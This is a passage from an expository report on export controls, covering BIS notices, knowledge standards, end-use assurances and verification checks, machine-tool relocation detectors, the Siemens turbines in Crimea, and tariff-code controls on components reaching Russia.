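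Real flags can overlap. A company founded in 2023 cannot have received advanced chips before October 2022, so it raises two BIS flags, one for its founding date and one for its missing purchase history. These are largely the same fact, so seeing both leaves the estimate much closer to 20 percent than to 75. A flag that many honest buyers share is also weak evidence. If 40 percent of honest buyers and 60 percent of diverters were founded after October 2022, the founding date would raise the chance of diversion only from 2 percent to 3. The estimate also depends on the share of orders that come from diverters. If that share were one in 500, even two strong, independent flags would raise the chance only to about 22 percent.

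### "Is informed" notices

BIS can avoid questions about what an exporter knew by telling it that a licence is required. This is called an "is informed" notice, after the wording of the clauses it triggers. It can cover a single shipment, or all sales of a product to certain buyers or countries. BIS may give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

BIS can send a notice letter quickly, base it on intelligence it does not want to publish, limit it to a few suppliers or products, and withdraw it without amending the regulations. A new Entity List entry, by contrast, needs the agreement of an interagency committee and appears in the Federal Register, where the buyer can read it.

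Three cases show how BIS has used this freedom:

- In September 2020 it wrote to suppliers of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, that certain exports to the company carried an unacceptable risk of diversion to military use. SMIC denied any military ties. BIS put it on the Entity List that December.
- On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Six weeks later, BIS published general controls on such chips. Nvidia received another notice in April 2025, for its H20 chip.
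- In May 2025 BIS told the main suppliers of chip design software, including Cadence and Synopsys, that they needed licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after a trade agreement between the two governments.

The first two notices covered the weeks or months before BIS had a formal rule or list entry ready. The third never became a rule or list entry, and it ended as part of a trade deal.

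The same features weaken notices as a control. A letter binds only the companies that receive it, so the buyer can turn to a competitor that has not received one. The public may learn of the requirement only because a listed company has to warn its investors. BIS also does not have to publish its reasoning, which makes it hard to challenge.

### Two cases about what the seller knew

In July 1998 IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia pleaded guilty to selling computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A civilian company in Russia could have bought computers of that class without an individual licence. The sale was an offence because the subsidiary had reason to believe that the laboratory would use the computers in work on nuclear explosives. The court imposed the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, and the Commerce Department added a civil penalty of $171,000.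 Knowledge was fairly easy to establish because the customer's identity was strong evidence of the end use.

The second case involved high-performance paint, an EAR99 item. The American manufacturer PPG had sought a licence to supply it to Chashma 2, a nuclear power plant that Pakistan's atomic energy commission was building, but had not obtained one. Staff at PPG's Shanghai subsidiary then arranged to send the paint through a Chinese distributor. According to prosecutors, they told the parent company that it was for a power plant at Dalian in China, for which PPG needed no licence. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in December 2010, and it and PPG paid $3.75 million in criminal and civil penalties for shipments worth about $32,000. PPG's share was $750,000, although the people who knew where the paint was going worked in Shanghai. The subsidiary's former managing director later went to prison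 for a year.

### Does the standard reward ignorance?

Critics of a knowledge standard object that it puts careful exporters at a disadvantage. A company that questions its customers will find red flags and must then resolve them or lose the sale, while a competitor that sells through a website and asks only for a delivery address may never see one. The ban on self-blinding does not fully answer this objection, because it forbids a firm from cutting off information that reaches it in the normal course of business but does not require it to collect more.

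Civil liability in the United States is mostly strict. BIS can fine an exporter that shipped without a required licence even if the exporter did not know it needed one, whereas a criminal conviction requires wilfulness. This gives exporters a strong incentive to check when the goods are listed or the buyer is on the Entity List, but a much weaker one under catch-all clauses that depend on knowledge. An exporter that sells an EAR99 lathe to an unlisted buyer without knowing that the order is for a missile factory does not need a licence, so BIS cannot fine it for shipping without one.

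Presumptions go further by treating missing information as a reason not to ship. One red flag covers a chip plant connected by a bridge or tunnel to another plant that makes advanced chips. BIS treats the two buildings as one facility unless it has issued an opinion that resolves the doubt. Under the suspended red flag on ownership, if an exporter could not find out the size of a listed company's stake, it would have to obtain any licence required by the owner's listed status. The November 2026 rule on remote access also creates a presumption when a data centre withholds information.

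But each of these presumptions depends on a particular fact, such as a bridge between two buildings or a listed shareholder, which a distributor that sells bearings by mail order may never learn. The 2004 proposal would have covered some of these sellers by basing knowledge on what a reasonable person in the exporter's position would have concluded. In return, BIS offered protection to companies that reported their red flags and how they had resolved them, and it expected to answer most reports within 45 days. Several commenters predicted that few companies would use the scheme, and some thought that applying for a licence would be simpler and probably faster. BIS withdrew the proposal, including the reasonable-person test.

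## End-use assurances and how they are checked

An exporter with doubts about an order usually asks the buyer for an end-use assurance. Licensing authorities also want one and often will not consider an application without it. A dishonest buyer can sign an assurance as easily as an honest one, so it is worth little unless somebody is likely to notice a breach and the signatory would lose something as a result.

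### Who signs, and who is bound

| Assurance | Who gives it | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use statement | The buyer or final user | Use, user, place and usually resale | The company that signs |
| End-user certificate | The buyer, with its government's certification | The same | The company, and its government as far as it vouches for the company |
| Delivery verification | Customs or another authority in the importing country | Arrival of the goods | Nobody, as regards later use |
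| Assurance between governments | The importing state | Peaceful use and onward transfer | The state |
| Contract clause | The buyer | Resale, or use in named places | The buyer, towards the seller only |

A government's certificate adds to a company's own assurance because officials can check whether the company exists and does what it claims. For most licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000, an American applicant needs an end-user statement from the Chinese Ministry of Commerce. A certificate provides much less assurance if the government wants the goods for its own army.

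Assurances between states are most common in the nuclear trade, where suppliers require the importing country to promise formally that it will not use the material or equipment in a nuclear explosive. Exporters and buyers can agree to a contract clause without government involvement, although the EU now requires exporters of certain goods to include one prohibiting re-export to Russia.

### What the buyer of a Japanese machine tool signs

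*For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), written for foreign owners by the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, reproduces two model letters that users address to the exporter. A third document, the End-Use Certificate, goes to METI, the Japanese ministry that licenses the export.

In the "Letter of Assurance", the user gives its name and address and then makes two main promises:

- It will use "the goods and their replicas" for civil purposes only, and never to develop or make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles.
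- It will never resell, move or export them. If it cannot avoid doing so, it will get the exporter's written consent first.

The first promise is broader than Article 4 of the EU regulation. An army workshop that used the lathe to make door hinges would break the promise, but Article 4 would not cover the hinges. The word "replicas" extends the promise to any copy that the factory builds, though the exporter is unlikely to learn of one.

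The other letter, the "Statement of Assurance", is narrower. It rules out only use for weapons of mass destruction, and it restricts transfers to other countries but not domestic resale. However, the user must promptly report any change in the facts or in its intentions.

Under METI's certificate, an owner that wants to resell the machine must explain the terms to the next buyer and obtain two signed copies of a new certificate, one for each party. The new certificate matters because, according to the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, a user's commitments last only until it sells or scraps the machine. But the new certificate is addressed to the seller, who, once paid, may have no further interest in what happens to the machine.

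The association also asks owners to consult their supplier before a merger, a bankruptcy, a disaster evacuation or a move ordered by the local government, since a user can unintentionally break its promise in any of these ways.

### What breaking the promise costs

The most dependable penalty is loss of supply. The association warns users that after a breach METI may refuse them new Japanese machines, and that they may lose servicing even for machines they have used properly. In *For local subsidiaries and local trading companies* (2024), it tells dealers that METI may ask the Japanese exporter to stop doing business with them if their customer breaks an assurance. These threats work on a factory that will need more machines and parts, but have little effect on a company set up to make one purchase.

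An entry on the Entity List extends the refusal to other suppliers. The seller can claim damages under contract law but must prove a loss, and a seller that has been paid in full may not have one. A contract can fix a sum payable on breach, which helps if the buyer has assets where the seller can sue.

Criminal law carries the heaviest penalties. Under the American statute, a person who wilfully makes a false statement to BIS about an export can go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States applies its export rules to foreigners abroad, but it still has to arrest them or persuade another state to extradite them. Many states, including Russia and China, do not extradite their own citizens.

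In practice, suppliers pay the large fines. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, cited two settlements in his testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget*: $252 million with Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, and $36 million in a Bosch case about the diversion of microelectronics and automotive software to a company on the Entity List. Both firms do business in the United States and can't simply disappear. The threat of fines gives suppliers a reason to question their customers' promises, even when US authorities can't reach the customers.

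### Visits by American officials

BIS sends officials to check end-use assurances in person. Before the goods leave, they carry out a pre-licence check to test whether the buyer is genuine. After delivery, they carry out a post-shipment verification, asking to see the goods and how the buyer is using them.

The Commerce Department's internal auditors describe the process in their Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). Analysts go through shipping records, licences and intelligence to choose shipments. An export control officer, usually stationed at an American embassy, arranges the visit with the company or its government, inspects the goods and recommends one of three ratings:

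- Favourable: the user is complying with the licence and the regulations.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of a breach, such as diversion or unauthorised use.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company was not at its address or would not cooperate.

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Export control officers made about 88 percent of the visits. Axios reported in June 2025 that BIS had 12 such officers overseas, which works out at roughly 135 visits each. By July 2026 the number of enforcement officials abroad had risen to 25, and Kessler was asking for 65. He also wanted to expand the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669.

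The annual report's main text does not break the 1,840 checks down by result. The best recent official figures come from the inspector general's audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus. BIS denies licences for high-risk goods to those two countries, so its analysts focused on shipments that buyers in other countries might pass on to Russia or Belarus.

| Fiscal year | Checks | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Share not favourable |
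|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 18% |
| 2023 | 502 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 20% |
| Both | 676 | 544 | 38 | 94 | 20% |

BIS told the auditors that a result of almost 20 percent showed the checks were effective. But officers found signs of a breach in only 38 cases, or about 6 percent, and could not establish what had happened in the other 94. The 20 percent figure is also not an estimate of how much trade is diverted, because BIS picked shipments that looked risky and its analysts did not pick them consistently. One analyst searched the previous 12 months of transactions, while another went back up to five years. Most did not say that they used BIS's targeting guidelines, and none carried out a risk assessment.

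The State Department, which checks arms exports, reports a higher share of unfavourable cases. They made up a little under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Its programme differs in the goods it covers and how it selects cases, so the higher share doesn't show that arms buyers are less honest.

The auditors also reviewed 157 of the Russia-related checks and found that 111 lacked supporting records in the case system. For seven of them, the analysts could not produce any documents, not even the report of the visit. Firearms moved from State Department to Commerce Department control in 2020, and staff from another Commerce agency carried out some of the firearms checks. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that BIS had given those staff no guidance.

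### The Unverified List

BIS can put a foreign company on the Unverified List when it cannot confirm that the company is a legitimate and reliable recipient. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, this typically happens because officials cannot find the company at the address on the export documents, or because the company cannot show them the goods or account for what happened to them.

Under BIS's *Unverified List* guidance, suppliers can no longer use licence exceptions for a listed company. They must file an export record for every shipment to it and get a signed statement from it before sending any item subject to the EAR that does not need a licence. Even EAR99 goods, which are normally shipped without an end-use assurance, therefore need one.

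In the statement, the company declares the end use, the end user and the country of destination, and promises not to put the goods to a prohibited use. Under the last clauses, which appear in the eCFR, it also agrees to cooperate with end-use checks, including visits by BIS officers, to account fully for what it has received and to hand over its records. The signatory certifies that they have authority to bind the company. If the statement is false, BIS has a clear breach to act on.

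The list is meant for doubtful cases, and a company can get off it by passing a check. BIS removed one Chinese and one Saudi company this way in October 2024, according to Global Financial Integrity, a research group. BIS can add a company to the stricter Entity List if the company itself blocks a check by refusing access, or if it gives false information.

BIS has used the Unverified List less than these rules suggest. In the Russia audit, none of the 29 unverified checks from fiscal 2022 led to a listing, and only eight of the 65 from 2023 did. Analysts conceded that they should have nominated the companies in 19 more cases. One company had not answered the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it. BIS also keeps an internal watch list, which triggers closer screening of licence applications.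 It took up to 706 days after closing a check to add companies to that list, and it never added 15 of the 94.

### Visits in China

American officials cannot inspect a Chinese factory without the Chinese government's consent. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials accompany the American officer. The company therefore knows about a visit in advance, and the Chinese government can delay a check by not scheduling it.

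Under a policy BIS introduced on 7 October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List after 60 days and on the Entity List after a further 60. JD Supra reported that on the same day BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List and removed nine whose legitimacy it had confirmed. In December 2022, BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because the Russian government had kept BIS officers out. The policy punishes a company for its government's actions, which is hard on an honest company but gives it a reason to lobby for the check.

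Verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, then fell to 174 in fiscal 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The timing suggests that the policy worked, although China's pandemic travel restrictions also ended in that period. Over five years the auditors counted 642 verifications and 9.35 million exports, or about one verification for every 14,600 exports.

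That ratio looks worse than it is, because the 9.35 million include soybeans and other goods that export control officers have no reason to check. BIS had made the same objection to the Russia audit. A fairer ratio would count only exports of controlled or high-risk goods, but the auditors did not calculate one.

The auditors' findings about the 642 checks that BIS did approve are harder to excuse. Of these, 99 were still open in the case system, including 23 that had never taken place, for goods worth about $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers did not know about any of this until the auditors told them, partly because the system cannot send reminders. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, analysts had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list, so later licence applications did not get the extra screening.

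In March 2025 an advocacy group cited reports that BIS had only two inspection officers for all of China, according to Axios (2025).

### Germany's post-shipment checks

In 2015 Germany introduced post-delivery checks, but only for small arms, light weapons and certain other firearms that it sells to states outside the EU, NATO and a few close partners. Before Germany grants the licence, the buying state must agree to a later visit. It must also promise not to pass the weapons to another user in its own country without German consent. The federal export office and the local German embassy then check whether the declared recipient still has the weapons.

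In 2025 German officials visited Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil to check end-use assurances, according to the government's arms export report, published by the Bundestag. If a state breaks its assurance or refuses a visit, Germany in principle stops supplying it with weapons of war and related goods until it corrects the problem.

The scheme has two advantages over the American one: the buyer consents in advance, and the recipient is a state that will probably want more weapons. Neither advantage would carry over easily to dual-use goods, because only a few states buy German rifles, while thousands of private companies buy German machine tools and many of those companies never deal with the German government. For dual-use goods, Germany relies mainly on written end-use declarations, its licensing decisions and information from its intelligence services.

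### Machines that stop when somebody moves them

Some makers build checks into their products. Mazak, a Japanese machine tool company, fits a relocation detector to its new machines. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* explains that any move trips the detector and prevents the machine from restarting. The owner then has to contact Mazak, which can ask where the machine is and who has it before resetting it. DMG MORI, another large maker, equips all its machines with GPS-based devices, citing unauthorised sales and bankruptcies.

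According to the notice on such machines, which the Japanese association reproduces, the detector also reacts to vibration above a set limit. An honest factory that rearranges its workshop or goes through an earthquake may therefore have to call the service office before it can use the machine again.

The reset lets the maker learn about a move and decide whether to re-enable the machine. If a lathe has moved from a bicycle factory to an unknown workshop across a border, the maker can refuse, and the lathe will not cut. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (2024) advises local dealers that the exporter may ask them for details of the new destination and use before a move. If the dealer is honest, the maker should then have the facts it needs.

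A detector that starts working at installation cannot react to an earlier diversion, though the maker's own engineers may notice one if they install the machine and can see where they are. It also cannot react if the owner starts making missile parts without moving the machine. A skilled technician might get round the lock by replacing the controller, though that is expensive and can ruin the machine's accuracy. Machines built before detectors were introduced, and those from makers that do not fit them, can be moved without triggering a lock.

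### Siemens's turbines in Crimea

In 2015 a Siemens joint venture in St Petersburg agreed to sell four gas turbines to Technopromexport, a company in the Russian state group Rostec. The declared destination was a new power station at Taman in southern Russia, a short distance across the water from Crimea. Russia had annexed Crimea the year before, and the EU had banned supplying energy equipment for use there. The contract prohibited the turbines' use in Crimea, and Siemens later said that the customer had repeatedly confirmed in writing that they would not go there.

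No control list covered the turbines, which were ordinary power station equipment. The joint venture delivered them inside Russia, so customs officers elsewhere had no chance to stop a finished turbine, and the only safeguard was the buyer's assurance about their end use.

In July 2017 Reuters reported that turbines had arrived in Crimea. Siemens then confirmed that all four turbines had gone there and had been modified. A second Rostec company, with almost the same name as the buyer, was building two power stations on the peninsula and said it had bought the turbines on the secondary market.

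Siemens sued both companies in Moscow to undo the sale and recover the turbines, and offered to refund the price. The court refused to seize the turbines while the case was pending and dismissed the claim at the end of 2017. Siemens's appeals failed. A Russian court was unlikely to order a state company to dismantle power stations that the government had promised to Crimea, but a judgment from anywhere else would have been hard to enforce because the equipment and the defendants were in Russia.

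In August 2017 the EU froze the assets of the two Rostec firms and of a Russian engineering company in which Siemens had held a minority stake. It also froze the assets of three people, including a deputy energy minister, and banned them from travelling to the EU. The United States imposed its own sanctions in January 2018. Both power stations opened later that year and reached full capacity in March 2019.

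The clause against use in Crimea did not keep the turbines out, but it gave Siemens grounds to sue and evidence that it had not agreed to the move. That evidence mattered in Germany, where prosecutors in Hamburg investigated Siemens employees. The lawsuits achieved little beyond a public record. The sanctions penalised those responsible for the breach and may have discouraged other suppliers from dealing with them, but did not lead to the return of any turbines. The power stations opened later than planned, though it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from sanctions and how much from working without Siemens engineers.

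Siemens's most useful response was to stop deliveries of power equipment to Russian state customers for a time and announce that in future its own staff would install such equipment at the agreed site. Its engineers would then notice if the site had no power station.

### How promises fail, and what catches them

An assurance can be false when the buyer signs it, or the buyer can break it later. The buyer can also keep its word until it sells the goods to someone who has made no such promise. Checks differ in how likely they are to detect each of these failures.

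| Check | False when signed | True, then broken | Next holder never promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and visits before delivery | Best chance | None | None |
| Installation by the maker | Good, if the site is wrong | None | None |
| Visit after delivery | Good, if the goods are missing | Only if the breach comes before the visit | Can find the goods gone, but not always where |
| Relocation detector | Poor before installation | Catches a move but not a new use | Good, once the new holder moves the machine |
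| New certificate at each sale | None | None | Good, if the seller asks for one |

End-use assurances that are false from the start usually come through brokers. C4ADS (2024), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that intermediaries in third countries were supplying foreign machine tools to Russian defence contractors after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Such a broker may give a real address, pass a credit check and sign whatever the seller sends. The best time to catch the broker is before shipment, by asking what it will do with a lathe when it has no workshop. Yet pre-licence checks made up only 3 percent of American end-use checks in fiscal 2025. Licensing officers and exporters do some of this work from their desks, but they can't see whether the workshop exists.

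A buyer who breaks the promise later is harder to catch, because so much depends on the date of the visit. Suppose a lathe lasts ten years and diversion, if it happens, is equally likely in any of them. One visit at the end of the first year can find at most one diversion in ten. A visit at the end of the fifth year can find up to half, but by then the lathe may have been making weapons parts for almost five years. A second visit would help, but BIS makes fewer than 2,000 checks a year worldwide and can rarely visit the same buyer twice.

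Nearly all paper assurances are weak when the goods pass to a new holder. A liquidator selling off a bankrupt factory may never have seen the letter its managers signed, and the buyer at the auction didn't sign it. Japan's certificate addresses this as far as a document can, by requiring a new promise at each sale. The relocation detector goes further because it works even if everyone has forgotten the paperwork.

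The turbines do not fit neatly into one column. Technopromexport's promise was false when it signed if it never meant to build at Taman, or broken later if it changed its plans. It also passed the turbines to a company that could claim to have promised nothing. A visit to Taman in 2016 would have been useful in all three cases, because it would probably have shown very little construction.

None of these checks works well against an owner that keeps the machine in place but changes what it makes. The address and serial number still match, and the detector is not triggered because the machine has not moved. An inspector might notice unfamiliar parts on the shop floor, but the company usually knows when the inspector is coming. A service engineer replacing a worn spindle is more likely to notice the change, because the wear can show what the machine has been cutting.

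## Control by tariff code for goods bound for Russia

End-use assurances and visits suit expensive machines that stay in one place, but most of the parts in a missile or a drone are small and cheap, and distributors sell them by the thousand to customers the maker never meets. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, such parts became the largest recent test of controls on unlisted goods. The United States, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and their partners soon restricted a wide range of exports to Russia, and Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of Russian weapons for investigators to take apart.

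### What was inside the weapons

In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published an early count of foreign-made components in Russian weapons and military systems. Byrne (2024), who directs RUSI's open-source intelligence team, told a US Senate subcommittee that the count covered 27 systems and at least 450 kinds of component, most of them from American companies. At least 80 kinds, or about 18 percent, were subject to US export controls. The 80 is a minimum, but it suggests that roughly four in five kinds were outside the lists. It also shows that Russia had been getting listed parts despite the licence requirement.

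*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) presents a larger body of evidence from Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones. Its field teams have documented more than 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. In a sample of 3,211 components from Russian weapons, about 53 percent of those in missiles and 68 percent of those in drones were foreign. The remaining components were either Russian or of unknown origin.

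Shahed attack drones, an Iranian design that Russia also builds, depend most heavily on imports. Investigators examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 of these drones and identified the brands of more than 1,400, all but 15 of which were foreign.

A brand name is weak evidence of who sold the part, or when. Chip companies often have their products made in other countries, and some of the parts were counterfeit. Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that the manufacturers had exported such parts directly to Russia since the invasion. Production dates are more useful, because a chip made in 2019 may have reached Russia legally. One Shahed recovered in April 2023 contained a voltage converter made in January by a company based in China, so the part went from factory to battlefield in about three months.

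A Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024 is evidence to the contrary. Of its components made in 2021, 29 percent were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those made in 2023. Russian industry had apparently replaced many foreign parts in that model, though this is based on a single missile.

### Why the lists and catch-alls missed them

Civilian parts below the control thresholds can sometimes replace military electronics built to withstand heat, shock and vibration, though they fail more often, as Daniel Salisbury explains in RUSI's *Can the Private Sector Help Cut Russia's Silicon Lifeline?*. Those failures matter less in a drone that flies once. The lists cover bearings only if they are made to very fine tolerances, but lorries and artillery use ordinary ones. Cheap machine tools, such as the lathes just outside the list entries, can turn many of the metal parts.

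The catch-all clauses already applied to Russia, which had been under an EU arms embargo since 2014, but they depended largely on what the exporter knew. According to Hayes, diversion typically happens at the distributor, after the manufacturer has made a legitimate sale. The manufacturer can tell that a part would suit a missile but may not know who bought it from the distributor. The distributor may stock hundreds of thousands of products and know each one only as a catalogue entry.

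### Fifty tariff codes

Governments responded by controlling goods by tariff code, which exporters can apply without measuring the goods or judging the buyer's plans. Customs services classify all traded goods by these codes, and most countries use the same first six digits, from the Harmonized System. Code 8542.31, for example, covers processors and controllers, whether they are for a washing machine or a server. From 2022 the EU banned sales to Russia of long lists of industrial goods identified by tariff code, and the United States used the codes to impose licence requirements.

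The United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan then agreed which codes mattered most. Their Common High Priority List has 50 codes in four tiers, according to BIS:

- Tier 1 is integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision-guided weapons and cannot make in the same quality or quantity.
- Tier 2 is other electronics, including parts for wireless communication and satellite navigation.
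- Tier 3 is divided into further electronic parts (3.A) and mechanical and optical parts such as bearings (3.B).
- Tier 4 is divided into equipment for making and testing electronics (4.A) and computer-controlled machine tools and their components (4.B).

The tariff codes were chosen largely on the basis of battlefield finds, according to the European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2023). Bearings for heavy vehicles were added in September 2023, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High-Priority Items* (2023), and five more codes were added to tier 4.B later. Such a short list was feasible because Russian designers reuse parts. Conflict Armament Research found identical foreign components in the satellite navigation systems of different cruise missiles, and matching parts in the on-board computers of a missile and a helicopter.

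The Common High Priority List shows exporters, banks and customs officers which shipments deserve the closest attention. The bans and licence requirements themselves are in each government's sanctions and export laws, which cover many more goods.

| | Technical control list | Control by tariff code | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings goods under control | Measured properties | Customs category and destination | Intended use or buyer |
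| What the exporter must establish | The item's specifications | Its code and where it is going | What the buyer plans to do |
| Who can check at the border | Somebody with the product data | Any customs officer, from the declaration | Hardly anybody |
| Usual failure | Goods just below the threshold | Delivery through another country | An exporter who does not know |

A tariff code has no technical threshold, so a buyer cannot avoid the control by choosing a slightly less capable product. If the four lathes compared earlier are computer-controlled, tier 4.B covers all of them, including the EAR99 one. The drawback is that the code treats chips for dialysis machines and chips for missiles alike. Governments could accept this for Russia because they lost little trade. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly study by the KSE Institute in Kyiv,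 found that Russia bought an almost negligible share of the sanctioning countries' exports of these goods even before the war. China buys a very large share, so treating it the same way would cost exporters far more.

The tariff code alone determines whether a sale is banned only when the goods go directly to Russia. Selling to Russia indirectly is also illegal, but an exporter with an order from a distributor in Turkey still has to judge whether the distributor will resell the goods to Russia.

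### The "no re-export to Russia" clause

Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main law on trade sanctions against Russia, addresses indirect sales by requiring exporters to prohibit re-export to Russia, or for use there, in their contracts. Fieldfisher's *No re-export to Russia clause* lists the goods covered: aviation goods and jet fuel, firearms, and everything on the Common High Priority List. The requirement took effect on 20 March 2024, but contracts signed before 19 December 2023 were exempt until 20 December 2024 at the latest.

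The "no re-export to Russia" clause is mandatory for EU companies, and for other companies when they export from the EU. Clifford Chance's *Guidance published on No Re-Export to Russia clauses* (2024) adds that the exporter must be able to prove to its national authority that the arrangements are in place. Sales to certain partner countries, including the United States and Japan, are exempt. Contracts with foreign public authorities have also been exempt since June 2024, provided that the exporter informs its national authority. The European Commission (2024) advises exporters not to sell to a buyer that refuses the clause.

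Article 12g also requires "adequate remedies" for a breach. The Commission wants them to be strong enough to deter breaches, and gives termination of the contract and a financial penalty as examples. Its model clause, which National Law Review reproduces, requires the buyer to promise compliance, use its best efforts to keep later resellers from defeating the ban, and set up a system for detecting breaches. The law firm Baker Tilly considers the model clause legally questionable, but exporters may write their own.

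In a hypothetical sale, a German company sells bearings worth €200,000 to a distributor abroad, and the contract sets a penalty of 30 percent, or €60,000, for resale to Russia. A Russian buyer offers the distributor 50 percent more than other customers would pay, or an extra €100,000. Even if the German company were certain to discover the resale and collect the penalty, the distributor would make €40,000 more than by selling elsewhere. If the chance of discovery were one in five, the expected penalty would be only €12,000. A much higher penalty would help if a court could make the distributor pay it, but as with other end-use assurances, the loss of supply is the stronger threat.

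The EU has added duties that do not rely on the buyer's signature. Since 26 December 2024, Article 12gb has required exporters of Common High Priority goods to assess the risk that their products will reach Russia, document the assessment, and adopt procedures to reduce that risk. Article 8a requires EU companies to make their best efforts to keep the foreign firms they own or control from undermining the sanctions, according to National Law Review's *Article 8a Best Efforts Explained*. The US takes a softer approach to customers. BIS has published best practices for the nine highest-priority codes, with a sample certificate for customers to complete, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*.

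### How much still arrives

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so researchers add up the exports to Russia that other countries report. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) used figures from 51 countries and Hong Kong for the 50 codes. Adjusted for inflation, exports of these goods to Russia fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then recovered slightly to $8.2 billion in 2023. Tiers 3 and 4 accounted for the recovery, while exports in the more sensitive tiers 1 and 2 fell again.

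The latest estimate, from July 2026, is Risinger and Hilgenstock's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, which combines United Nations trade data with Chinese and Taiwanese customs figures running into late 2025. They found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half and stayed that low for an extended period, although its arms factories needed more of them than before. About 75 percent now comes from China, up from 25 to 30 percent before the war.

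These totals are probably too low. Countries that trade with Russia have a reason to hide sensitive exports, and the United Arab Emirates, which supplied roughly 5 percent of the goods in 2023, publishes no product-level figures. The KSE Institute's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024) put imports of "critical" components at more than $22 billion in the first ten months of 2023, but it used a much wider definition, so its total is not comparable with GAO's $8.2 billion.

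Military purchases can also rise while the total falls. Byrne, whose team had studied companies linked to the maker of one Russian drone, testified that imports of microelectronics had in many cases increased drastically after the invasion. Total imports could still have fallen if arms factories got the parts first and makers of consumer goods went short.

### Routes through third countries

China sends Russia both Chinese-made goods and Western goods that Chinese companies pass on. According to GAO, the US State Department estimated that between the invasion and January 2024 Chinese companies supplied more than $2.3 billion worth of Common High Priority goods from producers in the United States and partner countries. Hong Kong took over much of the trade in processors and other integrated circuits that sanctioning countries had lost. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that Western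 chips still make up most of the supply. They found little evidence of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union partners, except for network equipment sent to Kazakhstan.

Trade routes can open and close quickly. India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of tier 3.A goods in an average month of 2023. Monthly sales rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then dropped to $7 million in September. In July a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks about payments for sensitive goods. Since December 2023 the United States has been able to sanction foreign banks that handle transactions for Russia's arms industry. Risinger and colleagues think the threat to the banks was probably the main cause of the drop, and that efforts to balance a fast-growing trade relationship played a smaller part. A bank that risks losing access to dollars has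 much more at stake than a distributor facing a contractual penalty.

### What Russia pays

Risinger and Hilgenstock also estimated prices. For each tariff code and month, they divided the trade value by the number of items, capped extreme prices, and compared what Russia paid with what other buyers paid. They then averaged the results, weighted by quantity. Records with item counts cover about 76 percent of the trade by value.

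On this measure, Russia paid China a premium of about 300 percent in 2025, or four times what China's other customers paid. The premium Russia paid to all its suppliers together, measured against the world price, was below 50 percent for most of the war and fell in 2025.

The two results are compatible because they use different benchmarks. Suppose China sells a part to other customers for $1, the world average price is $3, and Russia pays China $4. Russia then pays 300 percent more than China's other customers but only 33 percent more than the world average. Discounts from some non-Chinese suppliers lower the overall figure further.

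Tariff codes are a crude basis for comparing prices because a single code can cover both a basic controller and an expensive processor. A country that buys better products will therefore seem to pay a premium. Russia already paid China more than others did in 2021, which may partly reflect buying better products. The paper describes the trend without claiming that the controls caused it. The US Commerce Department estimates, as GAO reports, that Russia pays on average more than twice as much for microelectronics as it did before the invasion.

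Russia's "parallel imports", goods brought in without the trademark owner's consent, are a poor measure of the controls' effect. They fell 45 percent to $20.9 billion in the first eleven months of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026). But the scheme includes consumer goods, and part of the fall came after Russia removed some cosmetics and perfumes from it.

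### Cost, delay and denial

The controls have almost certainly made these goods more expensive for Russia. The US Commerce Department estimated that in 2023 Russia imported $5 billion less in critical items than it had sought. That is a loss to an economy at war, but it doesn't necessarily mean Russia built fewer missiles.

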